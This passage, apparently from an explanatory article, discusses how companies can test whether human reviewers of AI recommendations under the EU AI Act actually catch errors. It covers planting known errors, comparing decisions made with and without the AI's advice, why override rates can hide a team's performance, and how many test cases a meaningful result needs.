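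The available figures on time pressure come from pathology rather than business. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analyses 560 assessments in which medical experts made an estimate from a tissue sample, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 cases, about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgement with a correct one. Time pressure had little effect on how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. Similarly, recruiters in a hurry might be no more likely to abandon a correct judgement because of an AI score, but make larger errors when they do. This needs testing with recruiters before anybody relies on it.

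The reply is effective against the broad claim that people cannot oversee AI systems, but it does not help a company that has changed none of these conditions. It also leaves the burden of proof roughly where Green puts it. Walter (2023) likewise argues in a policy brief on the AI Act that human monitors are justified only where somebody has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for such tests to be compulsory. Even a perfect test result would not answer all of Green's objection, because reviewers who catch every mistake cannot justify a system that the organisation should not be using at all.

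### Planting errors

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, the manual mentions automation bias, and the stop button works. The invoice team with 94 errors might pass every item. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts such checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and override the system correctly. Experiments give much better evidence, but they take time and expertise, and the results may not apply in other settings. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. The draft European standard on human oversight also has a clause on testing for automation bias.

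The most direct experiment is to plant errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms. A company could run it like this:

1. Collect old cases with known answers, such as invoices that the company has since confirmed as valid or forged.
2. Attach a wrong recommendation to some of them and a right one to the others.
3. Have reviewers work through them at their normal speed, on their normal screen, without knowing which recommendations are wrong.
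4. Count how many planted errors they correct and how many right recommendations they overturn.

Without the last count, the company cannot tell whether review helps, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only planted errors.

The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers can easily spot a brilliant applicant with a score of 12, but the module's actual mistakes may involve an unusual page layout or a career break. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a forged invoice that the software does not flag. The proportion of errors also matters. Nearly a third of the mammograms carried a wrong suggestion, compared with only 8% of recommendations in the invoice example. Reviewers who meet an error every few minutes may become suspicious, and the test would then overstate how many they catch in normal work.

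Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The company should use the results to fix the process. If it uses them to punish individuals, reviewers will protect themselves by overriding more recommendations, and the blame will fall on them, as Green predicts. The company must also keep test cases out of live decisions, as AESIA recommends for its "forced error" mode.

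### Comparing decisions with and without the advice

Having reviewers record a view before they see the recommendation is a safeguard, and it also lets the company continuously measure how recommendations affect decisions. Each case then has an initial view, a recommendation and a final decision. Where the right answer later becomes known, the company can count how often reviewers changed a wrong view to a right one after seeing the recommendation, and how often they did the reverse. The tissue study counted changes in this way.

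Reviewers under pressure may select any initial view just to get to the score, so the company should check how long they spend on that step. Deciding before seeing the score also reduces over-reliance, so the results do not apply to a department where reviewers see the score straight away.

To test whether the software has improved on the company's previous process, the company randomly splits a set of old cases so that some reviewers see recommendations and others do not. Suppose that unaided reviewers make 110 errors per 1,000 invoices, reviewers who see recommendations make 94, and the software alone makes 80. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement over unaided reviewers, even though the software alone would have made fewer errors than the reviewers using it.

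The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the company cannot respond by dropping it. It can change how reviewers work and test again. For example, it could show them where the software usually goes wrong, or ask them to get a second opinion before they overturn a recommendation to which the software gives a high confidence score.

Recruitment is harder to test, because often nobody knows for certain which applicants were suitable. An employer can still measure how much the score influences its recruiters by giving two groups the same past applications with different scores, so that one group sees 62 where the other sees 74. If 30% of recruiters would invite the applicant with the lower score and 55% with the higher one, the score accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. This is useful evidence wherever the law depends on how strongly a recommendation influences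 a decision, though it does not show which decisions were right. The employer could also repeat the Washington experiment on its own staff, using matched CVs that differ only in signs of ethnic origin or gender.

### What override rates can hide

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, takes the least work to collect because the logs should already contain it. It is also the easiest figure to misread. In the invoice example, reviewers override 32 + 46 = 78 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 7.8%. The table shows three teams with that rate.

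| Team | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 70 | 8 | 18 |
| The team in the example | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| Overrides at random | 6 | 72 | 146 |

A manager who saw only the 7.8% could not tell these teams apart. As noted earlier, a very low rate is ambiguous too.

Setting a target for the override rate would make it misleading, because reviewers who must override 5% of recommendations will do so whether or not those recommendations are wrong. Green notes that guidance from some regulators treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives companies a reason to want some disagreement on record.

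To interpret override rates, the company can take random samples of overridden and accepted recommendations and have an experienced colleague decide each case again without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The accepted recommendations matter most because they include the errors reviewers missed. If 3 out of 100 turn out to be wrong, probably about 3% of all accepted recommendations are wrong, though a sample of that size gives only a rough estimate.

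### How many planted errors are enough?

A small test often can't show whether review helps. Suppose the invoice company plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30, or 60%. That is above the break-even rate of 57.5%, so the review seems to help. But another 50 errors would probably have given a different result. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. The score method, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of about 46% to 72%. The break-even rate falls inside that interval, so review could be adding errors or removing them.

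With 50 planted errors and a known break-even rate of 57.5%, the company could draw a conclusion only if reviewers caught at least 36 or at most 21. To distinguish a true rate of 60% from 57.5%, it would need about 1,500 planted errors, which is not feasible for most businesses.

The break-even rate is also uncertain, because it depends on the false-override rate, which is itself an estimate. If the test also includes 200 right recommendations and reviewers overturn 10 of them, the measured false-override rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2.7% and 9%. The break-even catch rate would then be between 32% and over 100%. The easiest way to improve the test is to add more right recommendations, since the company already has plenty and doesn't have to invent them. With 2,000 right recommendations and 100 false overrides, the range for the break-even rate narrows to about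 48% to 70%.

These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If five reviewers see ten planted errors each and one of them accepts everything, that person alone accounts for half of the 20 misses. The company should check each reviewer's results before it blames the screen design, and should treat the width of the interval as a minimum.

A small company can pool results over time, for instance by planting five errors a month and adding up the results after a year. It should start a new count whenever the software, the screen or the team changes substantially, because the old catch rate may no longer apply. Even a test that is too small to show whether review helps can reveal a serious problem. If reviewers catch only 4 of 50 planted errors, that is enough to show that they have stopped checking.
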